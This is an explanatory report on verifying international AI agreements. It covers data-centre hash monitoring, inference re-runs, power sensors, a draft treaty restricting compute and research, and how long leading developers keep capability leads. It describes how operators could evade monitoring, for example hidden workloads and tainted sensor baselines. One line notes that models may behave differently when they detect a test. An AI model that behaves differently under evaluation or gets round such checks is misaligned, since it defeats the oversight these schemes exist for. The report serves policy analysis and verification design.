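Companies and governments resist inspectors mainly because someone who comes to check one fact will see many others. Privacy-preserving verification tries to let the inspector learn only whether the other side followed a rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that studies such agreements, adds that an ideal scheme would protect both sides' most important secrets. The inspector's secrets include the questions used to test a model for dangerous abilities, because a developer who saw them in advance could train the model to pass.

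### A green light instead of a measurement

Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a warhead, and inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. They could check with a radiation detector, because plutonium gives off gamma rays at known energies. But a full measurement could also give clues to the warhead's design, which no nuclear state will show a rival.

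An information barrier is a closed box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the detector's reading with an agreed standard, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, and the box hides the reading and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

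Both the host and the inspectors have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. Designers therefore keep the electronics simple enough for both sides to examine. They can also build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

Harack explains in Lawfare that, to check AI, one state would run an agreed program on its private data and show its rival only the result. The rival would have to be certain that the right program had run on the right data. This is harder than measuring a warhead because a computation leaves no object to put in front of a detector. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that checking AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, but only if researchers develop secure and affordable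 ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

### Following one record through the system

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme for two rival states, each assumed to have the world's best hackers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the kind of monitoring device this scheme needs. Here is what would happen to one customer's question in a declared data centre.

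1. The two sides secure the site beforehand. Guards and cameras watch the building, and every cable to the outside world passes through the monitoring device.
2. The question comes in and the model's answer goes out. The device copies this traffic and computes a hash of it, a string of 256 bits that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash.
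3. The inspector receives the hash and notes the time. The data stays on the site, and the operator stores it along with the model's settings and the random numbers it used.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them. The operator can't substitute a more innocent record, because its hash wouldn't match.
5. The operator enters the matching records into a sealed evaluation room, whose computers have no connection to the outside. They check the hash, run the model again and compare the answers.
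6. The room releases a pass or a fail, and nothing else.

The re-run in step 5 works because a language model's choices are only partly random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a procedure in which the checker runs the same model with the recorded random numbers and counts the tokens that differ from the record. The checker can process all the tokens in an answer at once, which is much faster than generating them. According to *DiFR* (2025), a study of the same kind of check, running a modern model costs only a few dollars per million tokens, so checking a sample adds little expense. But the checker needs the model's weights, so the room has to be sealed.

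Inspectors could check training in a similar way, by re-running random segments from the developer's saved snapshots. This check is less certain because the results may match the original only approximately, and a developer might be able to fake a record of training that never happened.

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. The inspector's own processor computes the hashes and sends them out through an optical fibre. A splitter, which is a simple optical part with no software, gives the operator a copy of everything on the fibre, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can control the result.

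Hashes can still reveal information if each one covers too little data. A typical model chooses each token from about 200,000 options. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, an inspector could hash all 200,000 in advance and read every answer by looking up its hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with one specialised chip could guess sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest at least ten tokens per hash, or one hash for a long stretch of traffic.

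Storage would be cheap. A year of records from a site with 100,000 chips would fill an estimated 1,260 petabytes at most, or 45,000 ordinary hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and simple compression would greatly reduce the storage needed.

### How many records inspectors need to check

If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

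1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance. The total number of records doesn't matter, so a site that answers a billion questions a day needs no more checks than one that answers a million.

Cheaper training is therefore much less of a problem inside a monitored site than outside it. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s secretly uses some of them for a 100-day training run and files false records for that share of the work.

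| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of the site's work | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29% | 9 |
| 10^25 | 2.9% | 102 |
| 10^24 | 0.29% | about 1,030 |
| 10^23 | 0.029% | about 10,300 |

Each tenfold fall in the compute needed for training means roughly ten times as many checks. The extra work is manageable because computers do the checking and, according to the working draft, would screen millions of records a day. Satellites, by contrast, cannot detect facilities below a certain size.

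The arithmetic assumes that the operator can't predict which records the inspector will choose and that a re-run always exposes a false record. If a re-run does so only half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks.

Honest mistakes are a bigger difficulty. Suppose one in a thousand of an honest operator's records fails a check because of a hardware fault. An inspector who makes 300 checks then has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and one who makes 3,200 has a 96% chance. A single mismatch therefore can't count as proof of cheating. The working draft calls for both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that would ultimately establish whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate violation. Each further step would presumably expose a little more of the operator's data.

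Above all, the calculation assumes that the system covers every chip. Chips outside the system produce no records, so the inspector can't detect their misuse by checking more records.

### Work that leaves no record

Even a fully declared site could do hidden work if its chips have spare time. If they can finish all their declared work in half a day, every record will pass inspection and the chips will still be free for the other half. The monitoring device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it wouldn't directly detect the work. Inspectors therefore need some independent measure of how much computing took place.

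Inspectors could monitor electricity, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how tightly a power meter could limit hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared mode of operation, because some operations use far less energy than others and the operator controls the mix. That figure combines several worst cases that might never occur together, but the paper also describes a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity without changing the total energy.

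Re-running the declared work and restricting how the chips could operate lowered the limit on hidden computing to 5.9%. If that limit held at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the equivalent of 5,900 of them, enough for about 2 x 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or twice the EU's threshold. This margin is tolerable if a training run must reach 10^26 FLOP to be dangerous, but the checks would be useless if 10^24 FLOP were enough.

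Sensors are better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the current patterns of the chip's declared work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with ordinary inference, it detected all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

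The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip at a 100,000-chip site had a sensor and the rate held, inspectors would face over 11,000 false alarms an hour. The model in the test was also tiny by current standards, and no operator adapted its tactics to evade the detector.

The weak point is the recording of honest work that the program learns from. If the inspectors leave out some permitted activity, the alarm goes off constantly and they notice the mistake. But if the operator slips some AI training into the recording, the program can learn to treat training as permitted, and the alarm then stays silent when training happens later. Kimpson suggests that inspectors test the alarm by running known training on the chip, although this would not expose every kind of tampering.

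Two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson summarises, used labelled examples of training and inference to build programs that tell the two apart. The programs identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when training was disguised in some ways that were not in their examples. One team restored most of the accuracy with a second test.

### Six layers of evidence

No single device is good enough, so researchers propose combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) divides the task into four questions: whether the declared work happened as claimed, whether it followed the rules, whether all the work at known sites is accounted for, and whether there are any hidden sites. The paper then describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four by itself.

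| Layer | What the other side learns | What it depends on | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed statement of which program ran | The chips' designer and manufacturer | On some chips, but probably not secure against states |
| Network monitoring devices | Hashes, then a pass or fail | Guarded buildings and a sealed evaluation room | Designs and a pilot |
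| Power and other sensors | Signs of how much work took place, and what kind | Honest reference recordings | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee reports, within agreed limits | Employees willing to take the risk | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions | Liars giving themselves away | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can steal or intercept | The agency's skill and honesty | In use |

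The chips could give the most precise evidence, because all the other methods infer what a chip is doing from outside. Two existing features would help. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties put encrypted data into a protected area of a chip, where only an agreed program can read it. An Nvidia chip can already prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has current security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

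But these features protect customers against ordinary hackers, and an inspector would need them to withstand the chip's owner, who would have a government's backing. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated security features from leading companies. Chipmakers also tend to put speed first, and they usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

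Baker and colleagues expect that existing chips might need replacing, and their figures imply a cost of $120 billion for 4 million H100s. At the same price per chip, replacing the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would cost about $600 billion. Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this expense because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Engineers can also design them purely for security. The most thorough kind, which would record all data passing between individual chips, would still require changes to the equipment around those chips.

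The last three layers depend on people. They need little new technology, and they can catch a state that tries to defeat the devices, because tampering requires staff who might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to the first Gemini models. AI systems could shrink such teams by doing more of the work.

Combining imperfect layers helps a good deal if they fail independently. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But some might fail together. At a site with unregistered chips, the monitoring devices would have nothing to attach to, so only the three layers that depend on people would remain, with a combined chance of 66%.

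Shih and colleagues, a team of American, Chinese and European researchers, group the options differently in their November 2026 paper on US-China verification. They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods above, interviews fit most naturally under oversight, and monitoring devices under infrastructure.

Proof-based verification could reveal less than any other method. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them why. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model and without a sealed room. The working draft keeps these proofs in reserve until they are mature enough. Each proof also establishes only one specific claim, so inspectors would still need to know that the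 model in the proof was the one actually in use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite a finding that an operator could pass such a check cheaply with a "hollow" model.

### The room both sides trust

Most of these schemes ultimately depend on a facility that both states trust. The operator needs to know that no secrets will leave the facility, and the inspector needs to know that the facility's computers report accurately.

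Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the facility. The inspecting state would supply, guard and run the computers. The inspected state would control the outer room, including every cable and everyone who leaves. It could line the walls with metal to block radio signals and search departing staff for memory cards. Even if the computers were full of hidden spying equipment, it would have no way to send information back to the inspecting state.

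Harack and colleagues base their five-year estimate for regulating data centres on a plan that combines a facility like this with simple monitoring hardware in each data centre. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most sensitive work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They are less confident about a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which they rate only a "maybe" after the same five years.

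One option is a shared facility in a neutral country, which would need only one set of trusted computers. But developers would have to send their models there, and a building that held the secrets of every leading laboratory would be an extremely valuable target. The working draft instead puts an evaluation room inside each monitored site so that confidential data never leaves the site, though this means securing a great many rooms.

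Exact re-runs also work best on the same kind of chip used originally. If China used Huawei chips, American inspectors would need Huawei chips too, and might worry that those chips would give false results. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the untrusted chips but controlling everything that goes in and out of them.

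A test that returns only pass or fail protects secrets mainly because it reveals so little. A thousand such results can carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, and a one-terabyte model is 8 billion times larger, so nobody could steal a model this way. But a single bit can still be valuable if the question is "Does this company train its models with method X?" The operator would therefore have to approve the questions, or at least the kind of question, in advance. But the more it knew about a test, the more easily it could prepare a model to pass.

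The choice of who designs the tests is also political. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington is not much reassured by Chinese safety pledges that outsiders cannot check. Dong wants rivals to develop testing tools jointly before they trust each other, as the Cold War powers did. Dong also warns that models, unlike missiles, may behave differently when they detect a test.

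### What engineers have built so far

By late 2026, engineers had built and tested parts of such a system, but nobody had demonstrated a complete one at the scale of a frontier data centre.

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to this kind of check. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, it used confidential computing to run safety tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The pilot is good evidence that the basic procedure works between partners, but little evidence that the hardware would survive an attack by a hostile government.

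Two companies are testing other parts. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-runs on a rack of H200s. Its partner, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. Lucid has given control of the test plan to a government-funded team, which tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies have an interest in the field's growth, but Lucid's test is hostile and its results are published, a combination the field lacks more than anything else.

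Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their monitoring device. Their software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, but by their most demanding estimate, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. Specialised hardware should close most of that gap, because the main components are already on sale and in use. The German stock exchange, for example, runs dozens of similar devices to record the exact time of trades. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

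The working draft sets targets of installing a finished system within weeks or months and keeping its cost below 10%, ideally below 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. These targets are not estimates based on experience. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues could identify only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for the wider field.

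### What a pass or fail cannot settle

These methods protect trade secrets better than military ones. An operator could keep its code, data and weights private, but the inspectors would still need to know where the building was, roughly how many chips it held and how the cables ran. A defence ministry that worries mostly about air strikes would therefore gain little from a sealed evaluation room. According to the working draft, guards or cameras also have to watch the equipment, because nobody knows how to make it fully tamper-proof against a capable state.

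The need for guards also makes small sites expensive to monitor per chip. If guarding and inspecting a site cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), that would be $10 a chip at a site with 100,000 chips, but about $3,400 a chip at a site with 290. The higher figure is 11% of the price of a $30,000 H100 every year, which exceeds the draft's cost limit. Guarding the buildings where training runs could take place therefore becomes too expensive as the runs shrink, even though random checks remain cheap. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

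Nor can the devices find chips that a state has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem entirely outside their design.

All the monitoring equipment also needs the inspected state's permission. A state that agreed to it would give its rival strong evidence about the declared sites while revealing little about its companies' secrets. It could still have the equipment removed at any time. The hashes would then stop, and the rival would know at once that something had changed, but not what the chips were used for afterward.

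## Can governments slow the fall in training costs?

A training compute threshold would go out of date even with perfect monitoring. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by 3x a year, the slowest of the main estimates, a permitted run could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models in just over four years. At 16x a year, it would take 20 months. Instead of relying only on lowering the threshold repeatedly, some proposals would also slow the research that makes training cheaper.

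Slowing the fall in training costs could help a great deal, even if some research continued. If a ban reduced the yearly fall from 3x to 1.3x, the same threshold would last almost 18 years instead of four.

### A treaty that limits research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. Its draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until developers can do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. All four authors work at MIRI, which, according to Abecassis, wants an "immediate and decisive halt" to advances in general AI.

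The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto. These are the main rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Runs below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |
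| Research that would defeat these limits | Monitored or banned |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones above the limit. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because methods are expected to improve before any treaty takes effect.

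A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors its training code and data. It could begin only after an American and a Chinese on-site inspector had both approved in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away, but they would read the code, which companies guard most closely. Engineers are designing sealed evaluation rooms and pass-or-fail tests so that inspectors would not have to read it.

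How well the rule on clusters works depends on what a small cluster can train. At ordinary training speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an illegal run on an unregistered cluster is impractical today. But if the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls 3x a year, the same cluster could train one in about 67 days after three years.

Scher and colleagues worry that if the compute needed for training falls steadily, home computers would eventually be able to train advanced AI. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden drops. One estimate they cite is that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less still.

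### Would limits on compute be enough?

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so limits on compute might slow research without a ban on ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against 36 past pre-training improvements. The improvements came from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier versions of those models, whose developers had described their training in detail.

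For each improvement, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in that paper, and recorded how fast the hardware was. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 x 10^19 FLOP in all, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat all of its training runs in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no training compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check with short tests. But short tests can still require a lot of hardware. The researchers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s for one method of spreading a model across many chips.

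Barnett then considered two strict caps. One limited the total computing behind each improvement to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The other limited the hardware to eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the improvements.

The true effect could be smaller, because researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments or kept their chips running for longer. It could also be larger, because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each paper, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale that would have used more computing. The study also leaves out closed models and the later stages of training.

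A cap that blocked half of the 36 improvements might still have left much more than half of the progress, because the improvements were not equally important. The switch to the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and its inventors would have stayed well within both caps.

The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, twice Barnett's hardware cap, so researchers could have developed at least half of these improvements on unmonitored equipment. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws. By the same reasoning, US export controls on chips probably do little to slow Chinese research into better methods.

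Caps might work better in the future, because experiments are getting bigger. Among improvements that took significant computing to develop, the amount used grew about 2.5x a year. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical improvement of this kind would take about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. But some of this growth may have happened because researchers had more chips, not because their ideas required bigger experiments.

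### Deciding what to forbid

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

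That line would be hard to draw in practice. FlashAttention, one of the improvements in Barnett's study, speeds up a central calculation in Transformers without changing the result. It could make a model for reading medical records cheaper to train, but it would do the same for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues leave such cases to a technical body that would answer researchers' questions and update the rules. Even with that help, many researchers would probably avoid any project near the line.

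The authors agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because AI improves through both more computing and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also point to precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when private citizens produce it. Nobody knows whether this violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.

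Neither precedent fits AI very well. Nuclear weapons research began in secret government projects, but companies and universities around the world already know how to train AI models. The biologists at Asilomar weren't giving up a product worth billions of dollars.

### Checking on researchers

Inspectors can't count ideas, so they would have to track the people likely to have them. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how many people that could involve.

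| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country watching. They would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would mean about 40 interviews each working day, which is manageable. Interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would mean 560 interviews each working day.

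Inspectors could also find evidence of forbidden research in the training runs they approve. An unfamiliar method in a developer's code would probably have come from such research. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum.

A government could still run a secret research programme. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett acknowledges that states unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may also keep them out of classified research, but argues that other states might notice if the best researchers disappeared into a secret project, because so few people can advance the most capable AI. This argument is reasonable for a large programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

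The treaty's inspections would not solve this problem. Members could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites and leave the other to rely on its spies.

Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other state into the treaty by offering access to AI chips and threatening sanctions. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre began doing for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994. Denying chips to countries outside the treaty would prevent large training runs there, but Barnett's 2025 study suggests that it would hinder research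 much less.

Governments could also abuse the power to track scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think building superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards against governments abusing the tracking.

The treaty's largest drawback would be the loss of benefits from better AI. To reduce this loss, it would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. But the treaty would still prevent better general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The treaty's proponents argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the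 AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI surpassed people at everything. Most put it below 10%, and someone who put it far lower could reasonably reject the treaty.

Even a fully effective research ban wouldn't immediately stop costs from falling. Developers could still adopt methods that others have already published and train on the output of existing models. The treaty would require approval for training on the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic says Alibaba collected, but a developer with an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could secretly train on them in about three months.

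### When AI does the research

Controls on human researchers become much less effective if AI can do the research. Inspectors can interview a scientist or offer her asylum, but they can't use either method to learn what a model is doing on private chips.

This already seems to be happening at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the overall rate were 1.3x or 3x, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

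Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

A rough calculation shows what METR's estimate could mean for thresholds. Suppose that before the speed-up, training compute grew 5x a year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Together, these were equivalent to a 15x increase in compute each year. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, equivalent to a 225x increase (15 x 15). If actual compute still grows by only 5x, better methods have to supply the other 45x. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the original pace, they have to supply about 9x.

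The 45x figure is an estimate that assumes test scores rise steadily with compute, and some of the improvement may apply only to well-specified tasks or very large training runs. But even the lower figure is three times the rate of 3x a year that Scher and colleagues used in their argument.

METR's finding also weakens one of the treaty's assumptions. Scher and colleagues would let people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research substantially. By November 2026, Anthropic's models apparently could. A treaty signed now would probably also have to cover how people use such models, which would mean monitoring far more sites.

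Small clusters are again the main difficulty. At the earlier rough estimate of 33 copies per chip, 16 H100s could run about 500 copies of a model, comparable to the number of people now critical to advanced AI. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, so limits on compute would still slow them down, but less so if AI is good at finding improvements that need little testing.

Governments may not know when a model has become good enough at research to require these controls. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

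### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Losing track of existing chips | Owners defeating monitoring equipment |
| New approaches to AI, including heavier use of inference | Losing track of new chips | Political influence of AI companies |
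| Training a catastrophically dangerous model | Better distributed training | States refusing verification |
| Releasing such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Releasing a model that can survive without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical changes, such as war between the US and China | |

Most of the reversible losses are political. A new leader can admit inspectors whom the last one refused, but publishing a method can't be undone. Barnett based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. Even a reversible loss, such as a company's influence or a state's refusal, could easily last long enough for an irreversible one to happen. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

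For now, Barnett recommends five steps that are much cheaper than a halt:

1. Find out where existing AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them.
2. Keep chip manufacturing in a few places by restricting exports of the equipment.
3. Develop monitoring devices that can withstand attacks by governments.
4. Require AI companies to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and perhaps station inspectors permanently inside them.
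5. Begin exchanging information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

Someone who rejects MIRI's case for a halt could still support most of these steps, because governments would need similar information to enforce milder rules. But none of the five steps would slow the improvement in training methods, the first of the losses Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Barnett expects governments would need at least some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

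## Is monitoring worth building if it works for only a few years?

Cheaper training will probably defeat any monitoring system eventually, even if governments slow the fall in costs by limiting research. A temporary system could still be useful if a few large developers, whose data centres inspectors can find, develop dangerous abilities before everyone else does. Its value would then depend on how long the others take to catch up and what governments do in the meantime.

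### Why the largest developers get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a better model, which helps the largest developers too.

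Falling training costs can quickly give more people access to a given AI capability. Training a program to recognise pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with a certain dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the leading company becomes able to train one, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By that time the leading company's models can do much more, and may have newer dangerous abilities that nobody else's models have.

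Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Any one ability eventually spreads to developers that inspectors can't monitor, but the newest abilities keep appearing at the large developers they already monitor. This will remain true only as long as better models need training runs too large to hide.

### How long the lead lasts

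Consider a small developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 10^26 FLOP, the small developer can use 10^23, which takes 29 H100s 100 days. It can match the leader's new model once the compute needed has fallen 1,000-fold. If that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, and the small developer's own compute grows by a factor of g, the wait in years is

t = ln(1,000) / ln(r × g)

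The table gives the wait at the main estimates of r.

| Small developer's compute | At 3x a year | At 16x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grows | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Grows 1.4x a year, because chips get cheaper | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Grows 5x a year, like the largest runs | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The second row applies to a developer that spends the same amount every year. Growing budgets make the biggest difference when methods improve slowly. If methods improve 60x a year, the leader has less than two years, whatever the follower spends.

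Leaders can lengthen their lead by spending more. If the largest training runs grow 5x in a year and the small developer's don't grow, the small developer falls behind by another factor of five. For an ability that first appears a year from now, this adds about 1.5 years to the small developer's wait if training efficiency improves 3x a year, but only about five months if it improves 60x a year.

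Secrecy also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. If a small developer always learned new methods a year late, every figure in the first row would rise by a year.

Methods that help only at large scale could lengthen the lead much more. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that very small developers gained only about 1.3x a year from better methods, which would make the wait 26 years. But that rate comes from runs of around 10^16 FLOP, about one ten-millionth the size of the run in this example. Recent evidence that small developers catch up quickly also makes 26 years hard to believe.

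These figures assume that the small developer must train its own model. If someone steals or publishes the leader's weights, the wait ends at once. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, which is shorter than any figure in the table. A system that covered training but not releases would therefore protect a lead of several months at most for many abilities. To get the multi-year delays in the table, governments would also have to restrict releases and prevent theft.

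### What to do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous ability first appears and ends when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent such an ability from spreading would fail. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, governments could watch only large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

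Toner would use the buffer to build defences. Against hackers, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, get the best AI models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

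*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) would count most of this as resilience, which it defines as the capacity to adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes three kinds of adaptation: avoiding harmful uses, defending against the first harm, and remedying the damage that follows. For scam emails written by AI, for instance, these could mean prosecuting scammers, filtering mail, and refunding victims.

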